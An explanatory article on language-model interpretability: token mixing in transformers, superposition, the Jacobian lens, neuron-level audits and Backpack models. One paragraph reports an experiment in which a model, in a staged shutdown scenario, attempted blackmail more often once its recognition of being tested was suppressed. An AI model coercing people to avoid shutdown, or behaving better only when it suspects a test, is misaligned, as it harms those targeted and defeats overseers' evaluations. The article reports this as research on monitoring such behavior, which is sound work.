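# Language model architectures designed for interpretable internal representations

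## What it means for a representation to stay tied to a token

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or a fragment of a word. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer rewrites that vector, and the network makes its prediction from the final version. Anyone with access to the model can print all of these numbers, but very few of them have a meaning that a person could state.

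Most researchers who want to know what a language model's internal numbers mean build tools to examine the model after training. A smaller group changes the design before training, limiting what information some of those numbers may contain or what form they may take, so that people can read them directly. Published designs, from Backpack models in 2023 to Steerling-8B in 2026, restrict very different things. To understand these restrictions, readers need to know the ordinary design, the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models.

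### One sentence through a transformer

Before a language model can predict the next token after "The river bank", a program called a tokenizer replaces each word with an index into a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary for Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,256 entries. The model uses the index to look up a row in a table of learned vectors, and that row is the token's embedding. The row for "bank" is the same in every text, so at this stage it is clear which token the vector stands for. As *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) points out, an ordinary model uses the index only for this lookup. Every later step works only with vectors.

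The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) processes each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

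$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. Substituting each line into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big).$$

Real models also rescale the vector before each part of the model uses it. The survey omits this step because, for a fixed input, it mostly reweights the terms. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "bank" into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Here, "flooded" should get a much higher probability than "loan".

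The embedding remains a separate term in the sum, so its direct effect on the output scores can be traced. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this direct path can only affect predictions about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But each layer receives only the total, not the separate terms.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two jobs. One is choosing where to read. The head multiplies the vector at each position by two learned matrices to get a query $q$ and a key $k$, and the weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ is

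$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

with $d_{\text{head}}$ the length of the query and key vectors. In a model that generates text, $t'$ runs only over $t$ itself and earlier positions. The other job is moving content. A value matrix $W_V$ picks out what to take from each source position, the weights $A$ average the results, and an output matrix $W_O$ writes the average into the stream:

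$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_V\, h_{t'}.$$

Elhage and colleagues show that where an attention head reads can be separated from what it moves. If the attention weights are recorded on one run and held fixed on a second, the head's output becomes a linear function of its input. This separation also produces recognisable mistakes. If a single head in a one-layer model raises the chance of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because attending to "keep" shifts the prediction in the same direction whether the current word is "in" or "at".

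### Mixing a second token into a position

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "bank" at (2, 0) and "river" at (0, 2). Suppose also that one head, working at the position of "bank", puts weight 0.75 on "river" and 0.25 on "bank", ignores "The", and has value and output matrices that leave vectors unchanged. The head's output is

$$0.75\,(0,2) + 0.25\,(2,0) = (0.5,\ 1.5),$$

and the stream at "bank" becomes (2, 0) + (0.5, 1.5) = (2.5, 1.5). Diagrams will go on labelling this position "bank", but its entire second coordinate came from "river". One can undo the mixture here only because the two embeddings happen to lie along different axes. Give the vocabulary a third token, "shore", with embedding (2.5, 1.5), and the vector at "bank" now equals the one "shore" starts out with. The vector by itself no longer reveals which tokens went into it.

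The feed-forward layer makes it harder still to divide a representation among tokens. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\ x+y-3)$ outputs 1 on (2.5, 1.5), but it outputs 0 on both the share that came from "bank", (2.5, 0), and the share from "river", (0, 1.5). The neuron responds to the combination, so the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of that 1 belongs to each word. The result goes back into the stream and becomes part of the input to later layers.

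*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much tokens mix in BERT, an early transformer from Google that reads a whole sentence at once. It used gradients (how strongly a vector responds to a small change in each input) to estimate what share of each position's vector came from its own token. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at about 30% of positions. Diagrams that show attention as lines between words are therefore connecting mixtures of words, at least from the second layer up. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the stream of GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, into a token component and a context component, and finds that they point partly in opposite directions (a cosine of about −0.35). The paper interprets this as context overwriting token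 identity. A negative cosine alone is weak evidence for that, though the 2021 work on transformer circuits had also found hints of neurons and heads that erase what earlier layers wrote.

Mixing preserves the information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models send different input texts to different internal states, and that training preserves this property. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact input text from the internal activations. The clash with "shore" above therefore results from the hand-picked numbers. Different states can still be very close, however. Jaiswal and colleagues put pairs such as "1847" and "1851" into otherwise identical sentences and found that their vectors stayed close through most of the layers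 of a one-billion-parameter model.

Even when the text is recoverable, getting it back takes a special algorithm, and the text does not show what the vector at "bank" contributes to the next prediction.

### Token-tied and meaningful

An internal quantity is *token-tied* if the architecture alone shows which input token or tokens it stands for. It is *meaningful* if a person can state what it stands for and predict what changing it will do. A quantity can have either property without the other.

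TIDE, the Apple design already mentioned, supplies token-tied vectors that nobody has given a meaning. Its builders wanted better predictions for rare words, so they gave the model $K$ extra tables of vectors indexed by token. At every layer $\ell$ the model adds a weighted sum

$$m^\ell(v) = \sum_k \alpha^\ell_k\, M_k(v)$$

to the stream, where $M_k(v)$ is the entry for token $v$ in table $k$. The weights $\alpha$ depend on context, but the entries do not: $M_5(\text{"ibuprofen"})$ belongs to "ibuprofen" in every text and at every depth. What does that entry stand for? The analysis in the paper describes the tables by word frequency. In the last layer, table 5 gets a weight of about 0.31 on the rarest tokens and almost none on common ones. That is a fact about when the model uses the table, and it gives no help in predicting what an edit to one of its entries would do.

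*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, a representation that is not tied to an input token. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active internal features for "rabbit" and "habit". The word "rabbit" appears nowhere in the input, so the feature belongs to no input token, and inspecting the architecture would not lead anyone to look for it at a line break. Yet the feature passes the test for meaning. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote its line towards "habit" instead. When they injected a planned word of their choice into 25 poems, the line ended in that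 word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they studied, using a trained substitute network that imperfectly copies the original.

Ties to tokens may not be enough, because some of what a model computes, such as the rabbit feature, concerns words it has not written yet.

### More features than dimensions

If the vector at a position in the residual stream is a mixture, reading it one coordinate at a time cannot separate its parts. Rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to have its own meaning. Neurons inside a feed-forward layer are better candidates for this kind of reading, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

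Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A label for that neuron would have to list them all, and changing the neuron would disturb how the model handles all of them.

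The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents $m$ features in a $d$-dimensional space, with $m$ much larger than $d$. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean", that the network represents as a direction in that space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

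Features in the pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers as $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ on each neighbour and as −0.81 on the other two. A neuron that zeroes anything below a small threshold can remove these values. But if the features on both sides of a third are active together, the third registers as 0.62 even though it is inactive. Rare features are seldom active together, which is why the arrangement is worthwhile when features are sparse. It is far more useful in high dimensions, where the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

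The residual stream in a real model has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension could have written to it. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, however, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

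### What is constrained, what is free, and what it costs

Post-hoc interpretability applies outside tools to a finished model, as in the rabbit experiment, while intrinsic interpretability builds the explanation into the computation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of intrinsic designs, calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The survey still counts a design as intrinsic if it lets information bypass those components through a side channel, trading some fidelity for performance.

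Requiring a model's interpretable components to lie on the path of computation is a low bar. Every neuron in an ordinary transformer lies on that path too, so only the interpretability of the components sets these designs apart. A model can also meet the requirement while most of its computation bypasses the readable components through a side channel. Experiments are needed to test whether those components give a faithful account of what the model does. Even before any experiment, though, designs can be compared by which parts they constrain, which parts they leave free, and what drawbacks the constraint has. A design constrains a part by restricting its content or form so that people can read it. The drawback is usually higher validation loss, the average prediction error on text held out from training, but the constraint can also add parameters or slow training.

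MemoryLLM, from the same Apple group as TIDE, makes a compact test case. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, call the usual input to a feed-forward layer a "non-interpretable additive mixture" and take it away. Their feed-forward layers read only the original embedding $X_0$:

$$X_{L+1} = X_L + \mathrm{Attn}_L(X_L) + \mathrm{FFN}_L(X_0).$$

Unrolled as before, the stream becomes

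$$X_L = \Big[X_0 + \sum_{k<L}\mathrm{FFN}_k(X_0)\Big] + \sum_{k<L}\mathrm{Attn}_k(X_k).$$

Everything in the bracket depends on only one token. This constrained part is large, since feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical model's parameters. One can compute it once for the whole vocabulary and store it as a lookup table. It is also partly meaningful, since grouping tokens by the feed-forward neurons they activate produced recognisable clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places.

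The same equation also limits what the feed-forward layers can compute. The neuron that responded to "river" and "bank" together cannot exist in this model, because the feed-forward layer at "bank" never receives anything from "river". Only attention can combine information from different tokens. MemoryLLM predicts less well than an ordinary transformer. To close the gap, a variant called Flex-MemoryLLM gives some of the feed-forward parameters access to context again. At one billion parameters, the largest version of TIDE raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 61.4% to 63.7%. But TIDE adds its token-tied vectors to a complete transformer, so the original computation remains just as hard to read.

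In MemoryLLM, attention and the residual stream it reads are not tied to individual tokens. The lookup table gives exactly what "bank" adds at layer 12 in any text. But the heads at layer 13 read that contribution after it has been summed with whatever earlier heads brought over from "river".

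## How much can be read in an ordinary transformer

MemoryLLM gives up some accuracy so that people can read its feed-forward layers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much they can read in an ordinary model. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the University of Washington and the startup Goodfire each examined ordinary language models with new methods. They could read more than earlier work had suggested, so any special design now has to improve on those results.

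### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older technique, applies the model's final vocabulary-scoring matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer. Near the end of the network the list usually makes sense, since few layers remain to change the vector. At earlier layers it stops making sense, because a direction that represents "river" at layer 10 may not represent "river" at layer 40. A later variant, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the list matches the model's eventual output. The corrected lists tend to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

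Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive a correction from the model itself, with no training, and call the result the Jacobian lens. Suppose someone adds a tiny vector to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final vectors at $t$ and at all later positions then move slightly, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how. The researchers averaged these matrices over many pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. With $h_{L,t'}$ standing for the final vector at position $t'$, the average is

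$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{prompts},\ t\le t'}\ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

To read a vector $h_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual rescaling and its final matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging matters because the derivatives from a single prompt mix a direction's general effect with effects specific to that prompt. After averaging, a token scores highly if the vector would make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, across many contexts.

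Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, 21 reaches the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

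These readings are not token-tied, because nothing in the architecture ties "spider" to "webs" or to any other input token. If they are still meaningful, changing one should have a predictable effect. Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. To test this, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the stream contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the matching new answer on 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and on 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

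Swapping the intermediate word took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly. This gap would be hard to explain if the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", so that both swaps edited the answer and there was no intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream but has a disproportionately large influence on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of the unspoken step without the lens, by averaging the residual stream over other prompts that implied the same concept. They then split this representation into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part, roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, changed the answer as intended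 in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

Much of the computation does not go through the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in prompts built around a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also wrapped lines of text at the right width with no number visible in the lens; the character count appeared there only when a question required it. Deleting the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third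 of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether those layers hold nothing of this kind or the lens fails to detect it.

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. An average over a thousand prompts is a crude estimate of the direction a model uses. The error matters little to someone skimming a list for ideas, but a swap writes it into the stream along with the concept. A list of words also shows which intermediate results the model holds, but not how it computed them.

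In one safety experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was placed in a staged scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When the researchers deleted the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Silent recognition of the test may have kept the model from attempting blackmail before the edit. Another possibility is that the edit made it harder to write "this is a test", and the model reasoned differently because it had not written that sentence. The lens is useful for forming hypotheses about what a model is doing, but confirming them takes other experiments.

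### A few dozen components, or tens of thousands

The Jacobian lens finds intermediate results but not the parts that produce them. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted the parts. The main test model copies the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 46,080 components. A component is either one neuron in a feed-forward layer or one channel of an attention head. Both multiply a fixed vector $c_u$ by a number $a_u$ that depends on the input, and add the result to the stream. The direct contribution of component $u$ to the score of token $t$ is therefore

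$$\kappa_u = a_u\,\langle c_u, d_t\rangle,$$

where $d_t$ is the direction that raises the score of $t$ at the output.

Some contributions are negative, and the number of components needed to reach 90% of the score depends heavily on how one counts them. Suppose two components add 6 and 4 to the score of "flooded", a hundred others add 1 each, and another hundred subtract 1 each. The net score is 10, and the top two components are enough to reach 90% of it. If one ignores the signs, the total is 210, and reaching 90% of it takes 181 components. In Oskin's model, the median prediction takes 53 components by the signed count and 23,971 by the absolute count.

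Arithmetic alone can't settle which count is right. In the toy case, the signed count leaves out a hundred components that push towards the answer because another hundred push against it, yet deleting only the helpful hundred would ruin the prediction. Experiments that delete components are better evidence. Oskin removed components in order of signed contribution and found that removing 13, at the median, changed the predicted token. Removing the same number at random seldom did. Oskin also searched for a small set that could produce the token with every other component at that position set to zero. The median set had 8 members. Eight random components never reproduced the token in 115 predictions, and the eight with the largest contributions did so only 7% of the time. In twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the sufficient sets had between 2 and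 16 members, with the largest models at the low end.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. Eight components suffice at one position, but the rest of the text still goes through the full model. The search also checks each candidate set against the known answer, so it shows that a small set exists but could not have identified it in advance. More than one such set can exist. When Oskin started the search from a random set of components instead, about a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common. Tracing everything a prediction depends on back through the layers also brings in 1 to 3% of the model, or roughly 460 to 1,400 components here.

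Finding components turned out to be easier than determining what they respond to. The obvious method, comparing a neuron's input weights with the vocabulary, fails because the first two layers move the input token off the token axis (the directions that the embedding table and the final matrix use for words) and store it elsewhere in the stream. The stream turns by 81 degrees between layers 0 and 1, compared with 10 to 18 degrees per layer above that. The vector at "bank" still encodes that word, but the embedding table can no longer decode it.

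Oskin's remedy is a separate token table for each layer. For each token, the table records the average input to that layer's feed-forward block when the token is at a fixed position. Matching a neuron's weights against this table recovers 58.9% of the eight tokens that drive the neuron most, after a correction for chance, compared with 7% for the ordinary vocabulary. The method gets worse as the number of tokens to recover grows, and at 256 tokens out of 512 candidates it does worse than guessing.

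Even a correct list of the tokens a neuron responds to may have no single-word label. Only 28% of a neuron's response goes to tokens that form a recognisable group in the embeddings, and the vocabulary has no label for the other 72%. When Oskin sorted the remaining tokens by which earlier components supplied the signal, they fell into grammatical classes, such as modal verbs, third-person pronouns and words that open a sentence. A person can describe such a class, but a lens that prints single words has no way to represent it. Oskin also found that badly trained models can look more readable, so such scores mean little without a check on the model's quality.

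### Goodfire's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread most of the apparent evidence for superposition from neurons with mixed inputs, including some that he helped to produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

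His alternative explanation for neurons that respond to several different inputs is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily think its inputs were unrelated.

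Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1 is the most important result for the question of special architectures. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. He then trained versions of the same size on the same data, with architectural changes that the field has since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has several for different kinds of car.

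The comparison is some evidence against the idea that neurons take on unrelated functions because the network has run out of room. If that were the cause, one would not expect a change of architecture at the same size to help so much, and one would expect the small versions to be hard to interpret. It is less clear whether this extends to language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, which gives neurons near its output an obvious set of functions, and a language model has no such list. "Easy to interpret" is also a judgement, made here by someone with a thesis to defend. If anything, the result suggests that architecture matters for interpretability, since design choices made for other reasons changed how much of a layer people could read.

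For language models, Cammarata has done a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. He notes that the new figures depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three.

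In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove a given firing and which later neurons it affected, and grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others.

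Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, and a second model predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone. It could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron. In a harder test, the researchers deleted a neuron and substituted the predicted activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage they judged repairable. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. Still, Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

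Some support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons from open models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them for practical safety work. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered model behavior about as well as trained methods did.

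### Ninety percent of what?

Cammarata's essay was widely shared, and several prominent researchers objected to it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

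The figures of 90% and 0.01% are more compatible than they look, because Cammarata counts the neurons for which someone can state a main job, while Hilton is talking about how much of the model's workings anyone understands. A person could have an accurate description of every neuron and still be unable to explain why the model gave one answer rather than another, because the answer depends on many neurons acting together and on the information that attention passes to them. The measurements that Tigges and colleagues published three weeks later somewhat weakened the charge that the essay is a hunch. They didn't weaken Potts's other complaint, since describing neurons is only the first step in explaining a computation.

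A more specific problem with the sparsity result is that it comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which does not use experts, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, whereas the model Tigges and colleagues tested needed only 7.8%. The share falls as models grow, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

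This result is compatible with Oskin's eight components because the two tests have different criteria. Oskin empties a single position and requires only that the top token stay the same. The sparsity test removes neurons at every position and requires that the model's predictions as a whole get hardly any worse. Oskin's number is the more encouraging guide for explaining why a model wrote a particular word, but describing everything the model does requires more reading as the model grows.

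### What is left for special architectures to do

If most neurons have a function that someone can describe, and one matrix multiplication per layer shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, there is less reason to accept a higher validation loss for a readable design. These tools also work on models that people already use, whereas a new architecture needs its own training run. Cammarata's image models suggest that ordinary engineering may even improve readability without a trade-off. It is unclear how well these findings carry over to the leading commercial models. Gurnee and colleagues worked on Anthropic's own models, but testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the companies can tell whether Goodfire's techniques apply to architectures that are not public. Even so, testingthewaters considers it reasonable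 to expect that at least some of the work will transfer.

This is a good argument against designs that offer only recognisable labels. Finding a neuron for place names no longer does much to justify a model's constraints, unless its builders also show that an ordinary model of the same size does worse when read with the new tools.

The argument is weaker against designs that offer a guarantee, because none of these methods provides one. A description predicts most of a neuron's strong activations but leaves the rest unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior, if training reinforces it enough, might become automatic and never appear in the J-space. MemoryLLM's lookup table, by contrast, holds for every possible text and doesn't depend on sampling or on a description that might be wrong.

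But the table achieves this by leaving out context, and the unspoken steps come from context. It has one row per token, so it has no row for the phrase "the animal that spins webs". Anyone who defends a design of this kind has to explain where the model would represent "spider" and whether people could read it there.

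## Backpack models, which predict from a weighted sum of word vectors

MemoryLLM has one table row per token and leaves context to attention. The Backpack, an earlier design from Stanford University, takes this division further. It makes its final prediction entirely from a table with a few rows per token, and context determines only each row's weight.

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) wanted to change a model's representation of a word once and have the change work in every text. Suppose a model continues "The CEO believes that" with "he" far more often than "she". Replacing "CEO" with "nurse" reverses the preference, so it comes from "CEO". But in an ordinary transformer, an edit to the embedding of "CEO" passes through many nonlinear steps, and its effect depends on the rest of the text.

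### From sense vectors to scores

A Backpack has $k$ vectors for every token $x$ in its vocabulary, $C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k$, which Hewitt and colleagues call sense vectors. A small feed-forward network computes them from the token's embedding alone, so they are the same in every text. The output vector at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad \alpha_{\ell i j} \ge 0.$$

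The weights $\alpha$ come from an ordinary transformer that reads the text up to that point. An extra query-and-key step, like the first half of an attention head, turns the transformer's final vectors into weights. For each sense $\ell$, the weights over all positions add up to one.

The score for a candidate next token $w$ is the dot product of $o_i$ with that token's output vector $e_w$. Since a dot product distributes over a sum,

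$$e_w \cdot o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\,\big(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big).$$

Every term on the right belongs to one token and one sense, so the sum is an exact attribution of the score, which an ordinary transformer doesn't offer. The attribution doesn't extend to probabilities, because the softmax makes each probability depend on every score. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) describe the dot product in brackets as the meaning of a sense, which depends only on the token, and $\alpha$ as its importance, which depends on context. Because $\alpha$ is never negative, context can't turn a sense that favours a word into one that counts against it.

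The sense vectors are therefore token-tied by construction. Whether they are also meaningful depends on what the model learns.

Some older methods also fit the Backpack formula. Word2vec (2013) can predict a missing word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, which makes it a Backpack with one sense per word and equal weights. A single attention layer fits the formula too. The more recent Dual-Stream Transformer uses frozen token embeddings as attention values.

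### Two tokens, two senses

Suppose the text is "river bank" and the only candidates for the next word are "flooded" and "loan". If the output vectors are (1, 0) for "flooded" and (0, 1) for "loan", the two coordinates of a sense vector are its scores for the two words. The numbers below are invented, and the weights for each sense add up to one.

| Token and sense | Sense vector | Weight | Share of "flooded" | Share of "loan" |
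|---|---|---|---|---|
| river, sense 1 | (4, −2) | 0.75 | 3 | −1.5 |
| river, sense 2 | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| bank, sense 1 | (0, 4) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| bank, sense 2 | (2, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 | 0.5 |

The model gives "flooded" a probability of about 99%, and "river" supplies 4 of its 5 points.

Suppose someone wants to stop "bank" from suggesting loans and sets the word's first sense vector to (0, 0). The weights stay the same, because the transformer that computes them doesn't use the sense vectors. The score for "loan" falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the score for "flooded" stays at 5. In a text about mortgages, where the weight on this sense might be 0.9, the same edit would lower the score for "loan" by 3.6. The edit moves each word's score in the same direction in every text, by an amount that depends on the weight.

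### What the first Backpacks learned

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes on a public collection of web pages, with 16 senses per token. They compared each with a transformer as large as the one that computes its weights. The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, of which 124 million are in the weight network and nearly all the rest produce sense vectors. It reached a perplexity of 20.1, against 20.2 for a 124-million-parameter transformer. (Perplexity is the exponential of the validation loss, so lower is better.)

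The match is less impressive because the Backpack needed 37% more parameters and about 1.4 times the running time. Its lead over the comparison model also shrank with size, from 2.9 points of perplexity for the smallest pair to 1.0 and then 0.1. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical one of two nearly identical sentences, the Backpacks stayed at about 76% at every size, while the transformers rose from 77.8% to 81.9%. The Backpacks did better than the transformers at predicting the last word of a passage when it depends on distant context. In shorter runs with a medium-sized model, using more senses per token greatly reduced perplexity, from 38.6 with one sense to 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

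Training did not specify what each sense should encode, so the researchers scored the whole vocabulary with a sense vector and looked at the highest-scoring words. The same sense number had a similar role across many words. Sense 3 gives high scores to likely next words, such as "rate" after "interest" or "cutter" after "pizza". Sense 7 links names to their associations ("Apple" to "macOS" and "Siri"), sense 12 gives related words ("tasty" to "delicious"), and for verbs sense 14 gives typical objects ("build" to "bridges"). The senses differ from those in a dictionary. For example, one sense of "science" has "fiction" and "denial" near the top, and another has "settled". The top words only partly describe a sense, since every sense vector gives some score to all 50,257 vocabulary entries.

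Standard word-similarity tests, which compare a model's vectors with human ratings of word pairs, gave a less subjective check. On a set of verb pairs, similarity according to sense 14 had a correlation of 0.502 with the ratings, compared with 0.374 for the embeddings of GPT-J, an open transformer with six billion parameters. Sense 12 matched or beat GPT-J on three of the four test sets, though methods built specially for the task did even better. Choosing the best of 16 senses gives the Backpack some advantage in this comparison. The tests show that the vectors hold a lot of information about words, but not how the model uses that information to predict.

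### Changing behavior through the senses

Interventions are better evidence on that point. To steer the model towards a topic such as sports, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the weights of senses that favour words from the topic's name. They compared this with PPLM, a slower method that steers a transformer using gradients. When both methods put about 24% of texts on topic, the Backpack's output scored 0.90 on a measure of resemblance to human text, and PPLM's scored 0.81. With stronger steering, the Backpack put 35% of texts on topic with a score of 0.83, while PPLM put 38% on topic with a score of 0.41.

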